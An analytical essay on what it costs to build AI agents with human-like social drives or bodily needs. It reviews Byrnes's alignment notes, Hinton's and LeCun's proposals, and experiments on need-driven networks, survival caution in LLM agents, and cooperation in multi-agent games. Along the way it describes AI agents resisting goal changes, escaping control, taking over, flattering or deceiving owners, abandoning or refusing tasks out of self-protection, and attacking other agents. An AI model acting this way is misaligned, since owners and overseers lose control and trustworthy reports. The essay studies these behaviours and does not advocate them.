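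Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is part of what keeps people from always looking away, because it's pleasant to imagine oneself as compassionate. For an AI, he would probably also make paying attention to people rewarding in itself. This would make looking away less attractive, but it would also give a delivery robot a reason to linger in crowds. The robot might even stop for a shop dummy. Byrnes expects some errors of this kind, in which an AI spends effort on the welfare of things like teddy bears.

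### Small average losses and decisive ones

Suppose that 3 per cent of a company's decisions conflict with its agent's drives, and that each conflict costs 20 per cent of the decision's value. The average loss is 0.03 × 0.20, or 0.6 per cent. A company that earns its income from thousands of small decisions would hardly notice this loss, and might recover it by having fewer angry customers.

If two companies are bidding for one contract, however, a difference of 0.6 per cent can decide who gets it, especially when the quality of their bids varies little. If the quality of each company's bid varies by chance along a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of that variation) of 5 per cent, a company that is 0.6 per cent worse on average still wins about 47 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent, the same company wins about 20 per cent of the time.

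The average loss also doesn't reflect where the conflicts occur. Suppose losing a particular contest would close the company, and a conflict with the drives means losing it. With a 3 per cent chance of a conflict, the expected loss is 3 per cent of the company's value, five times the average loss. Over ten such contests, the chance of losing at least one is 26 per cent. Conflicts are probably more common than usual in these contests, because rivals have the most to gain there from lying or threatening. If each contest has a 50 per cent chance of a conflict, the company has less than one chance in a thousand of surviving all ten.

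An unconstrained agent can also ruin its owner with a single act. Suppose it has a 4 per cent chance in each contest of committing a fraud that closes the company. The agent with drives is then the better choice if its drives interfere in 3 per cent of these contests, and a terrible one if they interfere in 50 per cent. The choice therefore depends on how often the drives interfere when the company's survival is at stake, which a company can't learn from everyday performance. Byrnes's prediction of a drift towards selfish agents seems most plausible in markets where a few contests decide which companies survive. Developers could turn the drives down a little before each contest, as with the dials he described in 2021.

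### Three constraints on any plan

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines that somebody has built a ruthless AGI that learns the way a brain does and needs far less computing than most people expect. Other groups will probably have one within a year or two at most, and perhaps within months. He thinks any plan in this situation has to meet technical, strategic and buy-in constraints. The programmers must be able to install the motives they want. The AI must help to end, within months, the period in which somebody could release a machine that wipes people out. And the people building it must be willing to follow the plan.

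The strategic constraint rules out many safe and useful machines because they can't help protect the world from a dangerous rival. If the first company's AI safely cures cancer, the second company's AI is as dangerous as before. If the second company's AI safely proves a famous mathematical conjecture, there is still a third. Eventually somebody either loses control of an AI that seizes power or uses one to prevent this. Under this constraint, a 25 per cent loss of performance on ordinary work would matter little if the agent could still do the protective job. Avoiding that loss would not make up for being unable to do it.

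Delay may be the larger problem for social drives. The AI's reward function must be able to find concepts of human emotions inside the AI, and nobody has a complete account of those emotions. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI learn the concepts from videos of people, after which programmers would find and label the right ones. A sympathetic writer in the magazine Asterisk calls Byrnes's theory of the brain "far from validated in its details". The writer cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that the regions where Byrnes places the innate drives contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types. This finding fits the theory but doesn't identify the circuits he needs. The writer thinks proper tests would require huge brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. A company with a lead of a few months couldn't wait that long, so the research would have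 to be done beforehand.

Byrnes finds it easy to explain the idea of an AI with humanlike social instincts, and says it has broad appeal, sometimes even to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. But he thinks we will be lucky if the builders consult him at all before choosing "whatever reward function would superficially make for the most impressive publication". The second remark seems a better guide to what a competitive laboratory would do, because people can like an idea without committing to build it, and a researcher can publish a record game score much more easily than evidence that a machine is sincerely kind.

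A cheap imitation of the drive would make this worse. A developer could press a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, but Byrnes expects this to produce a robot that wants people to notice it following the rules and is ruthless and deceptive underneath. In a demonstration, it might look the same as a robot with the real drive. Byrnes also observes that language models already behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because they learned to imitate people. Researchers disagree about whether this will last as the models become more powerful. While it lasts, companies that sell such models get some of the benefit free and have less reason to pay for a built-in drive.

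### Maternal instincts and hardwired submission

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, proposed in August 2025 that developers give AI "maternal instincts". He argued that people won't be able to keep machines much cleverer than themselves submissive. He said the only familiar case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts. He claimed that rival countries would share the technique, because none of them wants AI to take over.

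Byrnes's theory gives this claim some support. He places social drives in the reward function, which is separate from the learning algorithm that makes an AI clever, so a country might be able to share the drives without sharing the algorithm. He adds that most groups working towards brain-like AI are strongly committed to publishing their ideas and code.

But a country gains when its rival's machines become gentler, so it has a reason to share the technique and leave it out of its own machines. A government's fear of its own AI could prevent this, but only if it outweighs its fear of the rival. Hinton may be right about governments that expect an AI takeover, but a government that mainly expects a war would probably accept the research and keep its unconstrained machines.

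The instinct itself also has drawbacks. A baby controls its mother largely by crying, and the supplier in the earlier example could use the same method on a motherly buying agent. Mothers also favour their own children over other people's, so an army could build a machine that was tender towards its own population and indifferent to everyone else. And mothers overrule their children for their own good, which adults may not want from a machine. Byrnes doesn't see much use for love as a separate ingredient, because he thinks engineering it would hardly differ from engineering Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

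Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that Hinton's idea was a simpler version of his own. He would hardwire AI systems to pursue only the objectives people gave them, within guardrails, and he named submission to humans and empathy as the two main guardrails. This is more attractive to a company than a motherly AI because the system would follow instructions.

Guardrails are hard to write. Byrnes says he has no idea how to make something complicated, described in ordinary language, the goal of a ruthless optimiser. He thinks the goal has to be simple, concrete or easy to check, or else tied to people's feelings. "Submission to humans" isn't simple, concrete or easy to check, and if the machine judges its submission by how pleased people are, it has a reason to flatter them. If it's meant to please them in the long run, Byrnes expects it to do better by taking over and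 brainwashing them. LeCun could reply that a fixed guardrail limits the machine's possible actions and doesn't reward it for pleasing people, but somebody would still have to specify which actions count as disobedient.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* supports LeCun's approach by arguing that an AI's motives needn't resemble human drives, as long as they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. If that's right, a developer might get enough safety from some plain prohibitions and skip the expensive neuroscience. The essay concedes that some standard worries would remain, including that an AI will find a harmful route its prohibitions happen to allow.

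### Owning an agent with a conscience

Empathy and submission conflict whenever an owner orders an agent to do something cruel. An agent designed to put submission first will act as kindly or as cruelly as its owner wants, while one designed to put empathy first may refuse to work, and the buyer has to decide how much such an agent is worth.

Suppose an agent refuses 20 of its owner's orders. A harmless order earns the owner 1, and an order that leads to a lawsuit costs 5. If 4 of the 20 would have led to lawsuits, the refusals save 20 and forgo 16, a net gain of 4. Refusing is profitable as long as more than one refusal in six prevents a lawsuit. But a sympathetic agent would also refuse orders that hurt people who will never sue, and a purely commercial buyer has no reason to pay for that. The problem would be worse for armies, because hurting people is part of their work. The roboticist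 Ronald Arkin's model of guilt for armed robots deliberately restricts a robot's weapons. Owners may also be unable to overrule an agent quietly. Byrnes expects many people to care about the welfare of charming AIs, so some customers could side with the agent.

Byrnes's preferred AI, a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", would be more independent than most buyers want. It would work out what is true about the dangers of advanced AI, tell people, and keep pressing when it thought they were wrong. Following instructions wouldn't be its main motive. Byrnes bases this preference on how people come to be proud of a trait. Someone may become a proud wine connoisseur because his admired friends are connoisseurs, or because he loves wine. An AI that learned honesty in the first way, from wanting a particular person's approval, would probably learn to seem honest to that person, which is easier than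 being honest. Byrnes would rather give it a strong dislike of being confused and let pride in honesty grow from that. The likely benefit for an owner is an adviser that reports bad news. A flattering agent could forecast that 95 per cent of parcels will arrive on time when the true figure is 80 per cent, and the owner would hire too few drivers.

Approval Reward might also make an agent easier to correct, which would be an advantage over an agent with bodily needs. Byrnes argues that an ordinary goal-driven AI will protect its goals, since it can't cure cancer next year if somebody changes what it wants today. People are more relaxed about changing their minds because, on his account, they mostly want to have whatever desires their friends and idols would admire. An agent built like this might accept retraining from somebody it admired. Byrnes notes that designers could use software that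 recognises particular people on video to choose whom it admires. But the owner would have to protect that choice, because a rival who won the agent's admiration could change its values too.

An owner also can't be sure that good behaviour will last. Byrnes spent a long time on the worry that people are honest partly because they might get caught, in which case an AI powerful enough never to get caught would have nothing to hold it back. He now thinks that pride in being honest can survive even when an AI has that much power, but only if its drives are set up in a particular way. A trial period wouldn't show whether the good behaviour would last, because the agent would know that its owner could still catch it.

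For a buyer, the worst outcome is an agent that escapes. Byrnes writes that if his AI cares too much about the future, it will try to escape control and deal with the danger itself, and if it cares too little, it will be bad at working out what matters. He tentatively expects that some level in between would work, because some people seem to have it. He thinks an AI designed from the start to act alone would almost certainly escape, but that programmers who don't take the risk seriously might agree to build it because "make an AGI that wants a great future" sounds harmless. Some of the broad appeal he reports may come from people who haven't considered that the agent might refuse an order.

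## Experiments with agents that have needs

Researchers have built several small agents with needs and measured some of the performance losses that could only be estimated from arguments about needs. Most of these agents sort images or carry food along a simulated corridor, so the results tell us more about how the design works than about how much performance a product would lose.

### A network that feeds on digits

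Man and colleagues gave an image classifier a need for the right learning rate, the setting that governs how much a network changes after each example. A network with a low rate is slow to drop old rules, while at a high rate each new image can undo what the network learned from the last. The network had to recognise handwritten digits or, in a second version, items of clothing. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise its learning rate, and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. Every 100 images or so, the network chose whether to "ingest" the current digit. To decide, it trained two simulated copies of itself on the images it had just seen, one at the current rate and one at the altered rate. If the second copy classified those images better, the network ingested the digit and its rate changed.

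They compared it with a network whose rate stayed at 0.005, the starting rate for all the networks, and with one whose rate drifted at random. To change the rules, they swapped the labels of two digits at a time, so that every picture of a 0 might now count as a "nine". They repeated each test 20 times.

With no swaps, the fixed-rate network was the most accurate. The network with needs was marginally worse, and it stayed close behind up to about 10 swaps per epoch (one pass through the training images). At 500 swaps per epoch, the fixed-rate network fell to near chance, which is 10 per cent with ten classes, while the network with needs kept improving. Man and colleagues plot the accuracies without stating them, so the small loss of accuracy with no swaps can't be given exactly.

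The advantage appears under extreme conditions. Five hundred swaps per epoch is one swap every 100 images, and 10 is one every 5,000. Man and colleagues suggest that recommender systems face shifts of this kind, for example when a pandemic makes people who used to want travel adverts want home furnishings instead, but a shift like that happens once in a few years. A delivery company whose cameras must tell kerbs from puddles is almost certainly at the stable end, where the need slightly reduces performance and adds nothing. The swaps also changed only the labels of images the network saw repeatedly, so the experiment didn't test how it would cope with new images, as a robot must when it meets its first flooded street.

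In another test, Man and colleagues alternated calm periods with stormy ones, in which labels changed often. The network with needs had the best average accuracy overall. But it raised its learning rate in each stormy period and then mostly failed to lower it, so it did relatively poorly in the next calm period. The fixed-rate network's accuracy collapsed in the stormy periods and recovered afterwards. An owner who expected labels to change often for only one month a year might prefer the fixed-rate network.

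It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from vulnerability. Man and colleagues write that a misread digit can lead the network to a bad choice, which then impairs later choices. In their published pseudocode, however, the learning rate changes by the effect the network predicted, regardless of the actual digit. If the full program works the same way, reading a 2 as a 7 does the network no direct harm. The method then amounts to a search for a good learning rate in which the digits determine whether to try a higher or lower rate next.

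A developer could run that search without giving the network a need. The simulated copies add two practice steps to every ordinary training step, which roughly triples the computing. With the same amount of computing, a developer could train three ordinary networks at different fixed rates and use whichever had done best on the last 100 images. Man and colleagues didn't test this alternative. They also didn't compare their network with Adam, a standard method that adjusts the size of each training step automatically. They argue that such methods build on past errors, which mislead when the rules have changed. That is a fair reason to expect Adam to struggle at 500 swaps, but it doesn't apply to the three fixed-rate networks.

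### What it costs to feed a partner

The digit classifier's need never conflicts with its job, because it meets the need by classifying well. Yoshida and Man studied an agent whose need can conflict with another agent's hunger. They borrowed the set-up from experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to each other through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each has high or low energy, and at every step high energy has a 10 per cent chance of turning low. The Possessor can eat the food to restore its own energy or pass it to restore the Partner's. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

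Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor under four conditions. In the first, it sensed only its own energy. In the second, it could also observe the Partner's. In the third, it couldn't observe the Partner's energy, but half of the Partner's distress counted as its own. The fourth combined this coupling with observation. Only the coupled agents learned to share, and only their runs approached the limit of 2,000 steps. The coupled agent that couldn't see its Partner's energy passed food very often, in case the Partner needed it. The one that could see it passed food mainly when the Partner's energy was low, so in this case observation made helping more efficient but didn't motivate it.

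The Possessor's distress formula makes low energy about 2.9 points worse than high energy. Looking one step ahead, a well-fed Possessor that passes its food has a 10 per cent risk of going low, an expected loss of 0.29. Relieving a low Partner is worth half of 2.9, or about 1.5, so passing is the better choice. If both are low, passing leaves the Possessor 2.9 worse off than eating would and gains it only 1.5, so it eats first. A robot with this coupling would look after itself before an injured stranger whenever both needed the same thing equally badly. Whether its owner would mind depends on who the other person is.

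Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, repeated the experiments and added a more realistic one, in which the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy from its outward expression. It learned to do this by matching its own expressions to its own energy. The agents were in a five-square corridor, with food at one end and the Partner stuck at the other. Pairs in which the Possessor could only perceive the Partner's state lasted about 350 steps. Pairs with only coupling lasted about 2,150, and pairs with both lasted between 2,600 and 2,800.

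The 350 steps are about what total neglect would produce, since an agent that starts at its set point and uses 0.003 units of energy a step runs out after 333 steps. Yoshida and Man don't calculate how much time helping takes, but the other figures in their set-up allow a rough estimate. One piece of food lasts an agent about 33 steps. The Possessor can feed itself in two steps, one to pick the food up and one to eat it. Feeding the Partner takes ten: picking the food up, four moves, handing it over and four moves back. So the Possessor has to spend about 30 per cent of its time feeding the Partner, and more if it overfeeds the Partner. The Possessor had no other work in the simulation, but a delivery robot would lose that time from its deliveries.

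Reading expressions this way also assumes that the other agent's body works like the helper's own. Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same fixed link between energy and expression. A robot whose low battery shows up as a dim camera couldn't learn from its own expressions what a hungry or frightened person looks like, so a developer would need another way to measure human distress.

A third environment bears on whether vulnerable agents will learn to look after each other without a built-in link. Both agents could move freely, and accidents sometimes left one immobile until the other brought food. Each could therefore gain from a habit of mutual rescue, and they shared one network, so whatever one learned the other learned too. They still didn't rescue each other unless they were coupled. The run ended for both agents when either starved, but that may have taught a neglectful agent very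 little, since agents are rewarded for moving back towards the set point and a well-fed agent loses almost nothing when a run stops. Christov-Moore and colleagues could reasonably object that such an agent isn't mortal in their sense, but nobody has shown that a mortal one would do better.

### Opening up the helper

Yoshida and Man's agents learned their behaviour, which makes it hard to see why they helped. In April 2026, Sanyal, an independent engineer, repeated the contrast in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* with a hand-specified controller that does not learn. It plans by predicting its own internal state and choosing the actions that lead to the best one. Its reward has no term for the partner's welfare. The partner's distress can affect a decision only by entering the controller's own distress, multiplied by a coupling weight λ.

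In the simplest task, the helper starts with 0.55 units of energy and one piece of food, and the partner starts with 0.20 units. Without coupling, the helper eats the food and ends at 0.79, while the partner ends at 0.19. With coupling at λ = 0.95, the helper passes the food and ends at 0.54, while the partner ends at 0.44. Helping lowers the helper's final energy by 0.25 units, or about a third, and raises the partner's by the same amount. In a longer task, where the helper must fetch the food and carry it across a corridor, coupling lowers the helper's final energy from 0.745 to 0.605 and raises the partner's from 0.02 to 0.27.

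The helper passes the food instead of eating it once λ reaches about 0.91. Below that, it counts the partner's distress but still eats. A company could therefore set λ at 0.8, truthfully advertise a robot that feels its partner's distress as its own, and sell a machine that keeps the food in this situation. In the corridor task a λ of 0.25 was enough, so the threshold depends on the task. An inspector would learn little from λ alone and would have to test the machine in many situations.

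Sanyal then disabled parts of the controller. When he cut the coupling or fed it a scrambled signal about the partner, the agent went from helping in every run to helping in none. A sham operation that left the coupling intact changed nothing. This is good evidence that coupling produced the help in this machine. It is weaker evidence that observation can't produce help, because observations couldn't influence the uncoupled controller's choices. Sanyal acknowledges this and doesn't claim that observation would fail in richer systems.

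He also varied the metabolic load, meaning how much energy living and moving used up and how much food gave back. Under a low load, every λ from 0.25 to 1 produced a rescue. Under a medium or high load, none did. The tests don't distinguish an agent that won't help from one that can't finish the rescue in time. Either way, an owner would have a machine that helps in easy conditions and stops in harder ones, when people are most likely to need it. The tests also covered a narrow range of λ. In the earlier example of the robot that resists being scrapped, accepting shutdown required a weight above six, and neither Sanyal nor Yoshida and Man tried a weight above one.

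### Walking into poison

An owner may worry less about an agent that shares its energy than about one that abandons its task. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, measured task abandonment most directly, using eight commercial language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model controlled a character on a grid. The character spent energy whether it moved or stayed still, gained energy from food, and died when its energy ran out. The instructions described these rules but did not tell the models to survive.

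In the test of caution, the models were told to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version and crossed a poison area in the other, where the instructions warned that a character that stepped on poison would die soon. The table gives the share of runs in which each model complied.

| Model | Safe route | Route through poison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% |
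| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

Average compliance across the eight models fell from 94 to 65 per cent. The individual percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six runs for each entry, so a single run changes a result by 17 points. The gap between 33 and 100 per cent is probably real, but the 33 per cent could easily have been 17 or 50.

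Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as a survival instinct that undermines reliability. How much an owner would lose is less clear than the table suggests. The three models that always complied scored 6.7 on progress northwards when there was poison, against 12.7 to 14 on the safe route. They seem to have died about halfway. If so, they lost the character without fetching the treasure, while the cautious models at least kept theirs. A model could also have reasoned that a dead character can't collect anything, which is sensible for the task and doesn't require a wish to live. A cleaner test would use a danger that the agent could survive long enough to finish the job, so that caution would hurt performance.

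GPT-4o made an average of 11 sideways or backward moves near the poison in a task limited to 20 steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku complied just as rarely but made only about one such move. This difference matters to an owner with a second robot waiting, who loses little if the first refuses promptly but loses the whole job if it hesitates until the deadline.

Nobody had built a need into these agents. Masumori and Ikegami think the caution comes from human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. The energy score was only a number in the text. A character with 5 units left ran on the same model as one with 300, so the agents weren't vulnerable in Man and Damasio's sense. The experiment is therefore better evidence about today's ordinary models than about agents designed with bodily needs. It suggests that developers may get some caution without asking for it, and that building in needs might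 add to it.

The larger model from each company went into the poison every time. More capable models may have less of this caution, or their makers may have trained them harder to follow instructions. The second explanation would be good news for a developer, because it implies that training can override the caution. It would also worry anyone relying on needs for safety, because a rival, or the developer's own sales team, could use the same training to remove the caution.

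Masumori and Ikegami also put two starving characters side by side with no food in reach. GPT-4o attacked the other character in 83 per cent of runs, and both Gemini models did so in half. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Adding one sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17 per cent. A disposition that one sentence can change so much is a poor basis for safety or for marketing. Still, the attacks show that an agent concerned for its own energy may take another's.

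### Reflexes that protect the owner's property

Some self-protection clearly serves the owner. Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, fitted a robot arm with a fingertip sensor and sorted contacts into four classes. If a touch is harmless, the arm compensates for it and carries on. It draws back smoothly from light pain, and faster and further from moderate pain, then returns to its task. With severe pain, it abandons the task, stops resisting and only holds up its own weight until a person steps in.

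Researchers tested a robot arm with reflexes by pressing it with a human finger at different strengths and by touching it with a plastic cup of boiled water. The arm pulled away from the cup by five degrees in every joint and waited four seconds before going back. The researchers didn't compare it with an arm without reflexes, so it's unknown how much damage the reflexes prevented or how much work they interrupted. A few seconds would be worth losing if that saved an expensive sensor. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain* called the work a first step that most robots could make good use of.

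When its pain is severe, the arm gives up control and waits for a person, which is the opposite of resisting shutdown. It can do this because it has no goal that depends on its own future. Its pain is a signal that triggers a movement and is not part of any reward function. The arm also doesn't learn to avoid the cup next time.

Later work has made the reflexes quicker to trigger and the skin easier to repair. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) announced a robot skin that detects pain and triggers a protective movement. *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, a thesis on the same skin, adds that it can locate a wound and that its pieces detach like Lego bricks for easy replacement. *Near-sensor Computing for Rapid Visuotactile Perception* (2026) describes a fingertip with circuits at the sensor that trigger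 withdrawal without going through the robot's main computer. The engineers on these projects want damage to be quick and cheap to repair. Man and Damasio wanted a skin that could detect a cut as a source of feelings, but a robot has much less to lose when its owner can replace the damaged part in a minute.

Reflexes may even improve on current practice. In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026) covered an industrial arm with pressure pads. They write that in ordinary industrial use, any collision these pads detect stops the robot. Their controller instead interrupts the task, withdraws the arm, returns it to its previous position and resumes the task. That should mean fewer stoppages, although they measured people's impressions rather than output.

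Babayeva and colleagues asked 15 people to compare three ways for a robot arm to withdraw from touch. One always made the same movement, one imitated human reflexes by varying with the place and strength of the touch, and one moved the touched part straight back from the contact. People rated the fixed movement as the safest, most natural and most human-like. The imitation of human reflexes did not rank first on any measure. The researchers suggest that people value predictability, and that a robot arm differs too much from a human one for the imitation to look right. With 15 participants and one arm, the finding is tentative, but it gives developers little reason to spend money on imitating biology when a simple rule pleases customers more.

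A reflex acts only after contact, so it would pull a delivery robot's wheel out of the water but wouldn't make the robot choose another street. A need, or a reward that accounted for repair bills, might overcome this limit.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares an agent with needs to a strong conventional agent that uses the same amount of computing. Man and colleagues compared a network with needs to networks without them, but the network with needs used about three times as much computing in training. Yoshida and Man gave their agents networks of the same size and the same amount of practice, but all of those agents had needs, so the results don't measure how much having needs reduces performance. Sanyal's controller involves no training. Only Masumori and Ikegami tested commercial models, and those models have no built-in needs.

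These experiments are also small. Man and colleagues' digit classifier has about 68,000 adjustable numbers. Yoshida and Man's networks have layers of 16 to 64 units, and the largest trained for 20 million steps. Nobody appears to have built a need into a frontier model, meaning one of the largest and most capable that companies train.

These small-scale results might not carry over to larger systems, where needs could help less or more. The classifier with needs did well because the fixed-rate network could respond to a new rule only by slowly changing its weights. A large language model can often pick up a new rule from a few examples in its prompt without changing its weights, so a need that tunes the learning rate might add much less. But a large agent that works for months might face more of the gradual wear and shifting conditions that supporters of needs have in mind, which hardly arise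 in a corridor of five squares.

A fair test would give an agent with needs and a conventional agent the same total amount of computing, including what the first uses to simulate and monitor itself. Designers would have to tune both agents equally carefully, and they could use the conventional agent's spare computing for a bigger network or more practice. Both agents would then do the same paid job in stable and in changing conditions, and the comparison would count the cost of repairs and refused jobs. The test would also need several sizes of agent, because an advantage that shrinks as the networks grow would matter little to the companies that build the largest ones.

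## Experiments with agents that have social motives

Researchers have mostly tested social motives in mixed-motive games, in which agents gain by cooperating but each can gain more by exploiting the others. A motive that makes an agent kinder may raise the group's total reward and still lower that agent's own. These games can reveal this disadvantage, which tests on a single agent would miss.

One widely used game is Clean Up, in which several agents share a field of apples and a river. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Waste collects in the river, and once there is enough of it, no apples grow. Any agent can clean the river, but cleaning earns nothing and takes time away from eating. An agent that stays in the field while others clean does best, but if every agent does this, none eats.

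### Equally kind agents, unequal earnings

In the newest tests, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) trained groups of five agents on the game Clean Up. Ordinary learners, rewarded only for their own apples, rarely cleaned. The most productive group had a benevolent term that increased each agent's reward when the others were doing well on average. That group collected 1,530 apples in 1,000 steps, but one agent got none. The two agents with the fewest apples did 96 per cent of the cleaning, while the one with the most ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. All five had the same kind of motive, so the unequal division of work and apples must have developed as they learned.

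A company that owned all five agents would have no reason to mind if one ended up poorer than the others, but if five rival companies owned one each, the company with the poorest agent would have paid for one that helped its competitors.

Mohamed and colleagues also tried a motive that penalises unequal earnings. In the best version, each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, so each earned about 270. The group's total was about 12 per cent lower than with benevolence. Someone who owned all the agents would prefer the benevolent group, but someone who owned only its poorest agent would prefer the fair one.

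Fairness reduced total earnings more in another of their games, Escape Room. With five agents, three must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 point each, and the two waiting at the door then earn 10 each. Ordinary learners never pulled the lever. Several groups with social motives reached the maximum total of 17, but the same agents pulled the lever in every game. When the researchers gave agents a record of past earnings to spread the losses more evenly, the total fell to about a quarter of the maximum.

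### Guilt and envy

Every agent in those groups had a social motive. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, also tested groups in which only some agents did. They took a formula from behavioural economics and adapted it to games that unfold over time:

u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

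Here u_i is the reward that agent i learns from, r_i is what it has just earned in the game, and N is the number of agents. Each e is a running total of one agent's earnings that fades with time, and the sums run over all the other agents j. The α term penalises an agent for having a lower total than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and the β term penalises it for having a higher one, which they compare to guilt. They got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05.

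The guilt setting is small, but the penalty applies at every step. Suppose the running totals fade by 2.5 per cent a step and an agent is well ahead of all the others. Eating one more apple gives it a reward of 1 immediately, but guilt reduces its reward by 0.05 in the first step, slightly less in the next, and about 2 in total. The agent does better to stop eating and clean the river, which lets the others catch up.

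Envy works by motivating agents to punish each other. Each agent can fire a beam that takes 50 from another agent's reward and 1 from the shooter's. If one rival is 10 apples ahead of an envious agent and the other three are level with it, the envious agent loses 12.5 at every step until the gap closes. It loses much less by firing the beam, but each hit reduces the group's total reward by 51 apples' worth.

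Hughes and colleagues tested these motives in Clean Up and in Harvest, a game in which apples grow back only where enough other apples remain nearby. They plot the gains in group return, and *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives final scores. Groups averse to inequality earned 275 in Clean Up, compared with 89 for a selfish baseline, and 750 in Harvest, compared with 485. The gains are large, but the exact ratios are uncertain because the selfish scores come from separate training runs.

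Guilt worked best in Clean Up, where in groups of five guilty agents, two came to do most of the cleaning. For guilt to work, though, guilty agents had to make up a large share of the group. Hughes and colleagues call them "quite exploitable", because a selfish agent can eat the apples that grow when guilty agents clean. A company that sold the first guilty agent in a market full of selfish ones would probably benefit little.

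Envy worked best in Harvest, where one envious agent in five was enough. That agent fined others that ate too fast, and they learned to hold back. Making only one agent envious is closer to what a single company could do on its own, but the group lost a great deal of reward to fines. The results are also for whole groups, so they don't show whether the envious agent itself benefited.

The hostile motive is therefore the one that works when few agents have it, which is awkward for the social-drives design. Byrnes would build an AI without spite or the enjoyment of fights and have it rely on sympathy and planning to deal with bullies. The agents in Harvest had no sympathy, so the experiment doesn't show that he is wrong, but it suggests that an agent that never retaliates will need good planning or kind neighbours.

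Two smaller games measured more directly how each motive affected the agent that had it. In one, a player could press a button that sent all its remaining apples to another player. The player could only lose by pressing it, so a purely selfish player never would, but guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than ordinary learners. In the other game, a player that had started with fewer apples could destroy the apples its partner had not yet eaten. Envious agents did this even though they gained nothing.

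Policing can also become excessive. Mohamed and colleagues tested the same formula in their version of Harvest, with seven agents and a newer learning algorithm, and the group's average score was −1,935. Even if no agent ate anything, it would take about 38 hits a game to lose that much. They explain that agents averse to being behind almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. A developer who copied the 2018 settings into a new market could get a price war instead of cooperation.

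### Which motives survive selection

A kind agent's losses matter more when its owner can replace it. Suppose two agents play ten rounds of a game in which each earns 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 a round if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Two kind agents, which always cooperate, earn 30 each, while two selfish agents, which always defect, earn 10 each. If a kind agent plays a selfish one, it earns 0 and the selfish one earns 50. Replacing one agent in a selfish pair with a kind one raises the pair's total from 20 to 50, but the owner who makes the change earns 0 instead of 10.

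If half of a large population is kind and partners meet at random, kind agents earn 15 on average and selfish ones earn 30. Owners who copy whatever earns more will switch to selfish agents. If every agent meets only its own type, kind agents earn 30 on average and selfish ones earn 10, so the same owners will switch to kind agents. Kind agents start to earn more than selfish ones when somebody deliberately pairs about 43 per cent of agents with their own type and leaves the rest to chance.

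In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) trained agents that learned during games and whose motives evolved between games. They drew five agents from a population of 50 for each game of Clean Up or Harvest. Each agent's reward was its earnings plus the output of a small neural network, which took in how well every player had recently done. The network could raise an agent's reward when another player did well, lower it, or leave it unchanged. An evolutionary algorithm copied the more successful networks with small random changes.

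When the researchers drew players at random and judged each network by its own agent's earnings, the networks tended to become selfish. In Clean Up, groups of these agents did no better than agents without a network, which ended with a total of 0. In Harvest, they earned only moderately more than the 400 that agents earn by grabbing apples as fast as they can.

Altruistic motives did well under two other arrangements. In one, the researchers ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped agents of similar rank. Group returns were then very high if the agents also had evolving motives, but sorting agents without such motives achieved nothing. In the other, the researchers drew players at random but gave all five the same reward network, which they judged by the group's total earnings. These groups did as well as the sorted groups with evolving motives and the inequity-averse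 agents of Hughes and colleagues.

The random arrangement resembles an open market, in which each company keeps or drops its agent's motives according to its own profits. Sorting by cooperativeness resembles a market in which companies can choose to deal only with partners whose agents have a good record. Wang and colleagues could sort reliably because they counted how many steps each agent had spent cleaning, but a company would have to rely on signals that a rival might fake. The shared network resembles a rule that every company must use the same drive, set by a regulator who considers everyone's results. Companies also choose motives deliberately instead of waiting for random changes, so a market might drop a drive that hurts performance much sooner than evolution does.

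Even a regulator would find it hard to write one rule for all markets, because different settings may call for different social motives. In the game Clean Up, a simple network that treated other agents' rewards as rewarding was enough. The game Harvest seemed to need a more complicated network that also kept others from taking too much.

### Cooperating only with cooperators

A kind agent could protect itself by being kind only to agents that are kind in return. According to *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), rational agents will exploit an unconditional cooperator, and a robust agent stops cooperating when it sees evidence that the other agent isn't cooperating.

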